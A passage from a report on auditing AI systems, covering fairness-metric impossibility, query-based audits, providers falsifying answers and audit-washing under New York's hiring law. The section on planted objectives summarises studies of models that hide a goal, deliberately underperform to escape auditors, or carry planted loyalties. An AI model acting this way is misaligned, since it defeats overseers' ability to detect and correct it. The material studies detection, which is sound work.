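| PPV | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| FNR | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| FPR | 6.3% | 2.9% |

All three gaps are within 5 points, but the tool still wrongly flags younger applicants more than twice as often as older ones. ProPublica complained about this kind of disparity. When error rates are low, a requirement should probably limit the ratio between the groups' rates as well as the gap.

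Results on real data are mostly encouraging. Bell and colleagues looked for selections that met all three fairness limits without losing accuracy. For employment in New York, with base rates of 44% for women and 49% for men, they found one for every list length. For a Ukrainian language exam, with base rates of 4% and 11%, they found none. However, their program had access to the true outcomes when it chose people, so the experiments don't show that anyone could build a tool to find such selections without that information.

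*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a practical method for adjusting a finished model's decisions to come as close as possible to satisfying demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity together. In the paper's experiments, this reduced accuracy only slightly. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets that found many models with small gaps on measures that are incompatible in theory. An auditor can use the base rates to calculate what is possible before setting a requirement.

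### Can the conflict be avoided or ranked?

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that must handle every possible combination of voters' rankings. Suppose stakeholders are voting on a minimum impact ratio, and each has an ideal figure and prefers options closer to it. Majority preferences then never form a cycle, and with an odd number of voters the median ideal beats every other option head-to-head. If preferences are arbitrary, such a winner may not exist. Endriss and Schmidtlein cite calculations for random rankings and an odd number of voters. With three options, over 91% of combinations have such a winner. With four options and at least three voters, the share is at most about 89%.

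*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* restricts preferences differently, by assuming that the value each person places on a system's behaviour is a weighted sum of fixed features. A planner can then maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. The paper tries this on people's preferences about kidney allocation and chatbot answers, among other things. The method also uses how strongly people prefer something, which Arrow's rankings leave out. With either restriction, the auditor would have to check that real preferences fit the assumption.

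If the conflict remains, somebody can rank the axioms in order of priority. The right order depends on how people use the system. Suppose everyone the tool flags must pay an extra deposit of £1,000. With FPRs of 20% and 5%, reliable younger applicants pay £200 on average and reliable older ones £50. Chouldechova calculates the effect of different penalties on two groups in the same way. With this deposit, equal FPRs should probably come first. If flagged applicants get free budgeting advice instead, a false alarm does little harm, and it matters more that the tool misses the same share of unreliable applicants in each group. The requirement should therefore specify the use as well as the tool.

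### Is disclosure enough?

Or an auditor could let the provider choose which axioms to give up, as long as it publishes the decision. This takes little effort and lets critics see the decision. But it sets no limit on how badly the tool may violate the axioms given up, and the provider will tend to give up whichever ones are inconvenient. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* predicts that audit firms will do much the same for paying clients, since they can pick the measures a system will pass.

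As an example of a firmer rule, the post suggests requiring a written justification before a company deploys a system whose FPR for one group is more than 20% higher than for the others. The letting agency's original tool would need one, and so would the more accurate version that passed the 5-point test. Disclosure seems most useful when it is combined with a limit like this and the provider commits to its choice before anyone runs the tests.

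### Who could choose?

As with the choice of test cases, neither the provider nor the auditor should decide alone. Where a decision affects people's legal rights, such as bail, a legislature or a regulator acting under its authority has the best claim, because it can be held to account and its choice would apply to every provider.

Within those limits, the people affected could decide more. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that stakeholders elect a small set of measures, using voting methods that represent different groups fairly, and set each measure's threshold at the median of their proposals. The researchers know of no research on how to choose measures and thresholds together.

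Separate votes can produce an impossible standard. Suppose stakeholders choose PPV, FNR and FPR, and the median tolerance for each is 2 points. With the letting agency's base rates, a tool that misses a fifth of the people who fall behind would need its flags to be right about 95% of the time to meet all three, and perhaps no such tool exists. Stakeholders should see this calculation before they vote. If they rank three or more complete standards instead, Arrow's theorem applies to that vote as well.

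### Do these theorems discredit axiomatic standards?

Some people argue that if no system can satisfy every reasonable axiom, a critic can find fault with any system and a provider can find an axiom that its system passes. The ICLR post argues that auditors of COMPAS could each cherry-pick measures to support a conclusion they had already reached, while courts continued to use the tool. It treats fairness as a political problem that needs power-sharing more than measurement.

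Others think the theorems help people write standards more honestly. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) predicts that impossibility results will help developers manage trade-offs explicitly. Endriss and Schmidtlein note that no rule can satisfy a set of incompatible axioms, but that the individual axioms are still worth thinking about. They quote the economist Charles Plott, who thought that when such a theorem shows that our principles are inconsistent, "our philosophical positions must be altered accordingly". They also cite Philippe Mongin, who warned against reading too much into technical results.

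The second view is more convincing, because vague standards contain the same conflict. If the letting agency promised only to be "accurate and fair to all age groups", its tool would still wrongly flag 20% of reliable younger applicants and 5% of reliable older ones, but the difference would be harder to notice. The critics are right, though, that making a requirement precise does not make its author's choice legitimate, and that the agency could pass a well-defined test and keep charging those deposits.

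## What can an outside auditor establish by querying a system?

Those fairness tests all start with a system's outputs, which an outside auditor usually gets by querying the system. Queries can measure rates and find violations if the provider is honest, but they establish much less if the auditor may be getting different answers than other users get.

### An honest provider

The hiring tool invited 30% of women and 40% of men to interview. An auditor who submits about 690 applications from each group can estimate that 10-point gap to within 5 points, at 95% confidence. Getting within 1 point takes about 17,300 from each group, because five times the precision takes 25 times the data. A large sample of men can't make up for a small sample of women, so *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures how demanding an audit is by the number of people the auditor needs from each group.

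New York's auditors have to compare many groups because the law covers combinations of sex, race and ethnicity. The quantity to estimate is then the largest difference between any two groups' rates. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares its own method with two older ones.

| Method | What the auditor does | Number of queries grows with |
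| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct estimation | Samples people from each group and compares the rates | k/ε² |
| Reconstruction | Queries the system until it can build a copy, then measures the copy | d/ε² |
| Bias probes | Submits one person from each group at a time and sees only how the decisions differ | At most (D + log(4/δ))/ε |

Here k is the number of groups, ε is the error the auditor will accept, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. The complexity of the models the provider might be using is d, and D is the complexity of the comparisons between groups that those models could produce. (The first two rows leave out a factor that depends only on δ.)

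Halving the error takes twice as many queries with bias probes, but four times as many with the other two methods. The provider also reveals less about its tool with bias probes, because the auditor learns that the tool treated a man and a woman differently without being able to copy it. The comparisons can also show where a disparity is concentrated, for example among applicants with little experience.

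However, Ajarra and Basu also prove that, at useful levels of error and confidence, the number of queries such an audit needs grows at least in proportion to D. The method therefore seems most useful when the provider uses a fairly simple kind of model and the auditor knows roughly which kind. For a large neural network, D may be so big that plain sampling needs fewer queries.

An auditor must still turn an estimate into a verdict. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which one side gets the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the law tolerated a gap of 5 percentage points, and the auditor found a gap of 10 points among 50 women and 50 men. The auditor couldn't conclude from these data, at 95% confidence, whether the true gap is above or below 5 points. The tool would therefore pass if the auditor presumed compliance and fail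 if the auditor presumed a breach. With about 490 people in each group, an observed gap of 10 points would be enough to show a breach at the same confidence level.

New York's rules call for statistically significant results without specifying whether to presume compliance or noncompliance. Cen and Alur point out that presuming compliance gives employers a reason to hand over as little data as possible.

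Auditors can also use queries to find violations of an axiom. For instance, they can test anonymity on any system that accepts people's rankings as input. A single violation shows that the system fails the axiom, but a sample with no violations rarely confirms that the system satisfies it.

### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access, the kind the lowest AI Assurance Level mainly relies on. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, and the model's "skeleton", meaning its structure without the trained weights. None of these shows what a particular model does, because two developers can start with the same data or the same skeleton and end up with models that behave differently. Querying the model does show this. It also exposes few trade secrets, and the auditor can keep using the same test when the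 developer redesigns the model.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had already argued the opposite in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An AI system has far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and misses rare failures. Queries also can't distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request only because a filter caught it, and the model would comply without the filter.

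Their example of what internal access adds concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics can only collect examples and look for a pattern if limited to queries. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can also check whether that activity encodes a user's claim to be conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, the chatbot almost certainly isn't adapting its answers to that claim.

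The table applies their kinds of access to this report's examples.

| Further access | What it adds | Possible use for an axiom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output probabilities | Shows how likely each answer was | Comparing two chatbot answers without hundreds of repeated runs |
| Weights and internal activity | Allows a directed search for failures, and study of what the model represents | Finding two nearly identical applicants whom a tool treats very differently |
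| Fine-tuning (training the model a little further) | Brings out abilities that earlier training had suppressed | Checking whether favouritism has gone or is only dormant |
| Training data, code, documents and internal tests | Shows how the developer built the system and what it already knew | Checking whether the developer kept each annotator's verdict |

The two positions differ less than they appear to. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and that some audits need more than queries. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful, and admit that thoroughly analysing the inside of a large model was still an unsolved problem, so white-box access mostly offered a way to work towards stronger assurances.

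Cen and Alur's argument works better for fairness rates than for voting axioms. Training data are only indirect evidence of whether a hiring tool treats women and men equally. But a reward model's training data contain the preferences that define Pareto optimality, and an auditor can't recover who preferred what by querying the finished model.

Providers worry that deeper access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the provider's servers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Both seem workable, although someone would have to settle disputes about which tests are safe to run.

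### When the auditor sees different answers

Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. That holds only if the provider gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else, and they leave manipulation to future work. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how few false answers it takes to change the result. Their lower bound on the number is

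(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group,

rounded up to a whole number.

In an audit of 200 women and 200 men, changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so changing 20 answers can hide a gap of ten points. If the audit covers 40 women and 360 men, changing four answers can be enough, because each changed answer for a woman moves the women's rate by 2.5 points. An unbalanced sample is therefore less precise and easier to falsify.

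As a real-world example of this worry, Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had cleaned up the scam advertisements Japanese regulators were finding, without systematically filtering out such advertisements.

A provider can also answer every query honestly and change the system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, assume that the new system must still give the audited people the same decisions, but can treat everybody else differently. They prove that, in the worst case, the demographic parity gap can grow by at least

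(N − B) / s_max,

where B is the number of people the auditor checks and s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap.

Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for jobs, and the tool invites 2,000 of the men and 1,500 of the women. The gap in invitation rates is 0.1. It would widen if the tool invited any of the 3,000 rejected men or rejected any of the 1,500 invited women, so N is 4,500. If the auditor checks 1,000 people, the gap can grow by (4,500 − 1,000) / 5,000 = 0.7.

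| | Men invited | Women invited | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During the audit | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 0.1 |
| Worst case afterwards | 5,000 of 5,000 (100%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 0.8 |

In the second row, the auditor has checked 1,000 of the invited women, and the tool still has to invite them. This is the best an auditor could do. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include only about 450 of the 4,500 decisions that matter, so the gap could reach about 0.91. Verma and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, if the provider can use a flexible enough model, no way of choosing the queries beats choosing them at random.

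Employers are unlikely to want to invite every man and reject most of the women, but the bound describes what the audit rules out, not what a company would do. When Verma and colleagues tried this with ordinary statistical models and neural networks, the gap grew less than the bound allows, because those models can't fit every possible pattern of decisions. But even an honest company updates its systems, and an audit of 1,000 decisions provides little evidence about a later version.

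The same problem affects other axioms. If a reward model passes a Pareto test on 628 pairs of answers and the provider then retrains it, the old result doesn't guarantee that the model will pass on new pairs. Checking a fingerprint of the weights would help only if the auditor could inspect the file the provider is actually using.

### Can the auditor prevent this?

One remedy is to hide which answers the auditor will look at. Godinot and colleagues propose this procedure:

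1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider records its system's answer to every case and commits to those answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a smaller, random set of cases. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval prevents the provider from learning which ones.

To make the results look fair, a provider now has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set. That makes it easier to catch with cases whose answers the auditor already knows, for instance from using the provider's public service. With k such cases, the chance of catching a provider that changes m answers out of n is

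1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ,

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a known case. If a provider changes two answers out of 400, q is 0.8 and the auditor knows five answers, the chance is only 2%.

Godinot and colleagues tested the procedure on three datasets, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. Detection was most likely for race in the COMPAS data on reoffending, where hiding the audit cases raised the number of changed answers from 39 to 156 and the chance of detection with 50 known answers from 68% to 90%. On a hate speech dataset in which the smaller language group made up 8% of the cases, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

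Even the 90% may be too optimistic. The theorem behind it gives a number of changes sufficient for the provider to pass, but fewer might be enough. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that about 95 changes would give the provider the 80% chance of passing that the researchers were aiming for. The auditor would then catch the provider about 75% of the time. The procedure is still an improvement, and it is fast, taking about a tenth of a second to retrieve one answer from a one-gibibyte database. But the procedure doesn't bind the provider to use the same system after the audit.

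An auditor's private knowledge can also help detect falsified answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider an auditor who has collected cases with known correct answers. For a hiring tool, these might be past applicants whom experts have judged suitable or unsuitable. If the provider has falsified many answers to equalise the groups' rates, its answers will probably match the experts' judgments less well than unaltered answers would.

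This check works only if the provider doesn't know what the auditor knows. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who has that knowledge can always give answers that look both fair and plausible. (They assume that such answers exist, since otherwise the auditor could find the tool unfair without an audit.) So a public dataset is a poor basis for the check.

The auditor also has to decide how far an honest provider's answers may differ from the experts'. A strict limit risks accusing honest providers, and a loose one lets dishonest providers hide more. For voting axioms, there may be no correct answer to compare with. The nearest equivalent would be a set of preferences that the auditor collected from stakeholders and never showed to the provider.

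Ajarra and Basu adapt their method to a provider that alters some answers. The adapted method needs somewhat more queries but still works as long as the chance of an alteration stays below one half. It therefore doesn't seem to cover a provider that reliably falsifies particular answers, which may be the kind an auditor should worry about most.

Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware could let an auditor establish more than queries alone. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Godinot and colleagues review earlier proofs that a developer trained a decision tree fairly, and certificates that check fairness on the data a system receives in use. Such certificates could address the problem that Verma and colleagues describe, because they would cover decisions made after the audit. However, the provider has to cooperate, and the calculations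 can require a lot of computing power.

Secure hardware runs a program in a protected part of a chip, so outsiders can check which program is running. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to use suitable machines. With either approach, the auditor should make sure the guarantee covers the service that real applicants use, rather than a model nobody uses.

For now, hidden test cases combined with private knowledge look like the most practical choice for a regulator that can require a provider to take part. They make cheating riskier but don't rule it out.

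### Is it the same language model?

Customers who pay for a named language model send text to an endpoint (the address of an online service) and get text back, but they can't see which model produced it. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Many companies compress models to save money, so such deviations need not be dishonest. But an auditor who tested the original would not know how the compressed version behaves.

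Bruckner's own test consists of simple prompts, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each is biased towards different answers, so the pattern of answers can be used to identify the model. Across 165 models, the full test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, which means that when the threshold is set so that the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models, it also wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors.

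That is good for one-word answers, but it would be weak evidence for an accusation. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would flag about 93 of them, along with about 66 that served the right one, so about 40% of accusations based on it would be false.

An endpoint can also serve the right model most of the time and a cheaper one for the rest. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this when the model's weights are public. The auditor runs a copy of the model and measures how probable each of the endpoint's answers is under that copy. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to raise or lower the probability of all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for such a shift. It then counts the answers whose probability is still unusual.

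The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time with 200 requests in 13 of 16 set-ups. The test never detected one substitute, an older release of the same model, at that rate, even with 400 requests. When that release produced 25% of the answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time. The models most closely related to the original are the hardest to tell apart from it and also the most likely substitutes.

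Allowing for honest variation makes substitution harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes checking where an endpoint's answer ranks among many answers from a reference copy. When *API-TAIL* calibrated this test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, the test never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that tests for telling one model from another may not detect a change in the configuration of the same model. It also cites research that found software-only checks unreliable against subtle substitutions. All these methods need a trustworthy reference for comparison, which the auditor would have to get from the provider if the model's weights are secret.

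### Searching for a planted objective

Even an auditor querying the right model may not know what to ask. Suppose a chatbot that recommends university courses secretly favours one institution, but only for one question in 10,000. An auditor who sends 300 random questions has a 97% chance of missing this.

Researchers have studied this kind of search by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, the model had a hidden objective and had learned not to reveal it. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams found the objective, but their success relied heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

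*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by mixing two models that deliberately underperformed on some tests with three that did not. After 160 hours using prompts and measurements of internal activity, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three of the others. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

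Training was still the most effective method. One correct example was enough to bring out the underperformers' full ability. But training sometimes improved the other models too, so the auditors couldn't treat an improvement as proof that a model was one of the underperformers. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had one team of auditors and very few models, and that they had trained the underperformers specifically to escape detection.

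*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which more access did not always help. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses.

| Tools available to the agent | Share of investigations with a correct guess |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
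| Chat plus the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat plus internal "steering" towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best black-box tool used a second model to write many varied beginnings of texts for the target model to continue. This requires more access than many public chat services give, because they don't let users submit raw text for the model to continue. Tools that used the models' internals did worse overall, though they helped with some of the easier targets. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator agent often failed to use a tool, or couldn't tell useful evidence from noise. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger investigator might benefit more from internal access.

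*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) suggests a middle way. It reports that a small amount of extra training on a fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. Nobody has yet compared this properly with other methods.

These exercises suggest that an auditor with just a chat window should draw only modest conclusions from finding nothing. Access to training data was decisive in one exercise, and further training helped in another. But internal measurements often misled the auditors, so the exercises don't show that deeper access always gives better audits.

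### Which axioms need more than queries?

To test many axioms from social choice theory, the auditor also needs a record of people's preferences, which neither queries nor white-box access can supply. If an axiom concerns how a model learns from preferences, the auditor may need the provider to retrain the model as well. The table assumes that the auditor gets honest answers.

| Axiom | What queries can show | What else the auditor needs |
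| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | An estimate of the gap | Each person's group |
| Equal error rates and calibration | Flags or scores | Each person's group and true outcome |
| Individual fairness | A pair of similar people with very different decisions | An agreed measure of similarity; weights would help the search |
| Counterfactual fairness | Decisions about altered applications | A causal model, which no access to the system provides |
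| Pareto optimality of a reward model | Scores, if the provider lets the auditor see them | Judges' verdicts on each pair, or the original annotators' individual verdicts |
| Pareto optimality of a chatbot | The chatbot's answer and some alternatives | Stakeholders' preferences between those answers |
| Anonymity and neutrality of a system that accepts rankings | Violations, by comparing two sets of rankings | Nothing more to find a violation; the exact rule to prove compliance |
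| Participation in a system that accepts preferences | How the answer changes when one stakeholder's preferences are missing | That stakeholder's preference between the two answers |
| Participation or clone robustness in preference training | Only how the finished model behaves | Individual training records, the training code and repeated training runs |
| Any axiom for a public consultation | Nothing, since the rule is not in the chatbot | The votes and the exact rule for counting them |

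## Would formal criteria make audit-washing harder?

An auditor with good access can still write a report that makes a bad system look acceptable. Formal criteria such as axioms would make some kinds of audit-washing harder, mainly those that depend on vague standards or on picking a measure after seeing the results. They would do little to stop a company from hiding or ignoring an unfavourable audit. Evidence from New York and the leading AI developers suggests that both problems are serious.

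### The charge against audits

Goodman and Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022) argues that an audit without clear standards gives false assurance, lets the company take credit for work it hasn't done, and can even excuse the harm it was meant to prevent.

One of their examples concerns companies that must pay for an outside assessment after settling privacy cases with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessor checks whether the company meets its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times in the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

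In Goodman and Tréhu's main example, the risk of audit-washing is harder to blame on the auditors, whose independence they accept. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit from two outside experts, whose final report in July 2020 was scathing. But nobody had defined beforehand what would count as failing, and nothing obliged the company to act. Its chief operating officer promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals.

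For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed the field, identifying 438 people at 189 organisations and receiving 152 replies, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. The researchers asked 43 of the auditors for a link to their audit process, and seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. About 65% lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems by a set date, and 80% had recommended changes that the organisation did not make. The sample is small and mostly American and European. The survey also predates the first compulsory audits in New York, so these percentages may have changed.

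Of the respondents, 47% thought a law should define exactly what an audit involves, and 53% thought it should only provide standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an audit firm, worried that a law requiring "audits" would attract disingenuous businesses. Cathy O'Neil, who ran another, worried that lawmakers would write a definition that was too narrow.

### What happened under Local Law 144?

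New York City's law on hiring tools provides some evidence for both worries, because it prescribes a formula but leaves many decisions to the employer.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
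| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether its use meets this test, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

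The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below the federal guideline of 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told the same research group that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The researchers stress that their data can't prove selective publication, but selective publication could easily produce numbers like these. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get bad results. If all 50 with good results publish but only one of the others does, the public sees 51 audits, of which 50 look fine.

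The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department in charge had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of their complaints never reached the department.

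A formula did not guarantee consistent reviews. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells services related to the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and publication. Better criteria could settle some of these issues in advance. But the department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and better criteria don't help if reviewers don't apply them.

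The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had flagged. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but such evidence would be hard to find without actively checking for violations.

### Do AI developers act on what outsiders find?

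The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers the companies that build the most capable models. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of the findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

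These figures probably understate how often companies act. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would be among the 86%.

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that financial auditors report a material misstatement even after the company corrects it, because the error is a reason to doubt the company's other claims. A developer that quietly fixes one failure before release may have left similar ones in place, and other developers learn nothing from the failure. By this reasoning, the requirement for the housing charity's reward model should oblige the auditor to publish a failed first test even if the corrected model passes the second.

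### What would formal criteria improve?

The best argument for formal criteria is that people can fix them before anyone sees the results. Suppose a doubtful tool has a 30% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests. It passes 30% of the time if the auditor has to name one test in advance, but 83% of the time if the auditor can run all five and report the best result. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of the hiring company Pymetrics in which the company helped decide what the auditors would ask. Naming the test in advance would have shown readers what the parties had agreed to ask, though it would not have made that audit independent.

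A formal criterion also exposes a company that changes what it measures. The employer in the warehouse example could report an impact ratio of 0.75 for interviews one year and 0.93 for hiring the next, and appear to have improved. If the requirement names interviews, anyone who compares the two reports will notice the switch. If the employer had only promised to "monitor our tools for bias", both reports would satisfy the promise.

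Other people can also repeat a formal test. The Comptroller's review shows the value of a second look, but the staff could only recheck audits that employers had published. If an auditor keeps the data confidential, a precise axiom doesn't make the audit any easier to recheck.

Precise questions may also be easier to answer and act on. Raji and colleagues suggest replacing "Is there bias?" with, for example, whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act. They cite climate reporting as a warning, since even after US regulators had issued guidance, some companies disclosed nothing, some used boilerplate and others published detailed emissions figures.

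### How could a provider game them?

A provider could choose axioms that its system already satisfies. For example, a chatbot that ignores everyone satisfies anonymity. Someone other than the provider should therefore choose the axioms. Manheim and colleagues propose a standing board to make that choice, on which developers, auditors, regulators and the public would all have a say. They argue that a fixed standard would soon be out of date, citing ChatGPT's change from handling only text to also handling and generating images in less than a year.

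An axiom should remain useful longer than a test for a particular dangerous ability, because it concerns preferences and outcomes regardless of the model. The test cases, judges and tolerance would still need regular revision, but a board could revise them without reopening the debate about the axiom. However, the industry could dominate the board, and Manheim and colleagues admit that their proposal would not by itself prevent this.

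The choice of test cases offers another opportunity for audit-washing. For example, OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath without the public knowing. Keeping the auditor's cases secret and replacing them after each test is a good but expensive defence.

New York's rules let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. The rule has a sensible purpose, since 2% of the 450 applicants in the warehouse example is nine people, too few for a reliable rate. A better requirement would make the auditor combine several years of data, or else report "no conclusion" for any group that is still too small.

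The provider may also define the system's boundary in a way that favors it. Cen and Alur note that Local Law 144 leaves open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. Suppose a tool passes 40% of women and 40% of men on to recruiters, who then interview a quarter of those women and half of those men. The tool's selection rates are equal, but over the whole process 10% of women and 20% of men get interviews.

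| What the auditor examines | Women | Men | Women's impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| The tool and the recruiters | 10% | 20% | 0.50 |

Both ratios are correct. A requirement can prevent the confusion by specifying that it applies to the decision applicants actually receive, but it can't extend the law to a system that the law leaves out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concluded in September 2026 that New York's law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

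Manheim and colleagues warn that a numerical limit tends to become a target. If an employer knows that 0.8 is acceptable and improvement costs money, it has a reason to stop at 0.8. This is a fair criticism of any threshold a company can check on its own data before the audit.

A test on fresh, secret cases is less vulnerable because the provider can't predict the sample. In the charity's 628-pair test, a provider with a violation rate of 0.9%, just inside the 1% limit, would pass only about 8% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate below about 0.18%. The provider therefore has to aim well below the stated limit, though it still has no reason to improve anything that the auditor doesn't measure.

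### When a good score hides a bad purpose

A system can also pass an honest test and still do harm, because the test doesn't examine whether the system's purpose is a good one. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) gives the example of a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted what each patient would cost. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting need more directly would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

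An auditor who tested this tool for calibration could have passed it with cost as the outcome, but would have found the problem with illness as the outcome. So the critics are right that the axiom alone offers no protection, but requiring the outcome to be named and justified gives them a specific choice to challenge.

No such correction can address other purposes. Raji and colleagues recount that the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy for all demographic groups under a civil liberties organisation's testing method. That claim did not answer the legal and ethical objections to how the company had obtained people's photographs.

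Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. For the letting agency's tool, an auditor would ask why the agency predicts late rent rather than, for example, which tenants a payment plan would help. The auditor would also find out whether the agency or a software vendor holds the records of changes to the tool, who pays the extra deposits when the tool is wrong, and whether an applicant can get a mistaken credit record corrected.

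Ragnedda and Ruiu agree with the objection that auditors have no business deciding policy, but reply that the questions only reveal choices somebody has already made. A bigger problem is that a company could answer all four questions in fluent, reassuring prose. The questions therefore also need checkable criteria where possible. For example, a requirement could be that every rejected applicant can reach a person with authority to change the decision within ten working days.

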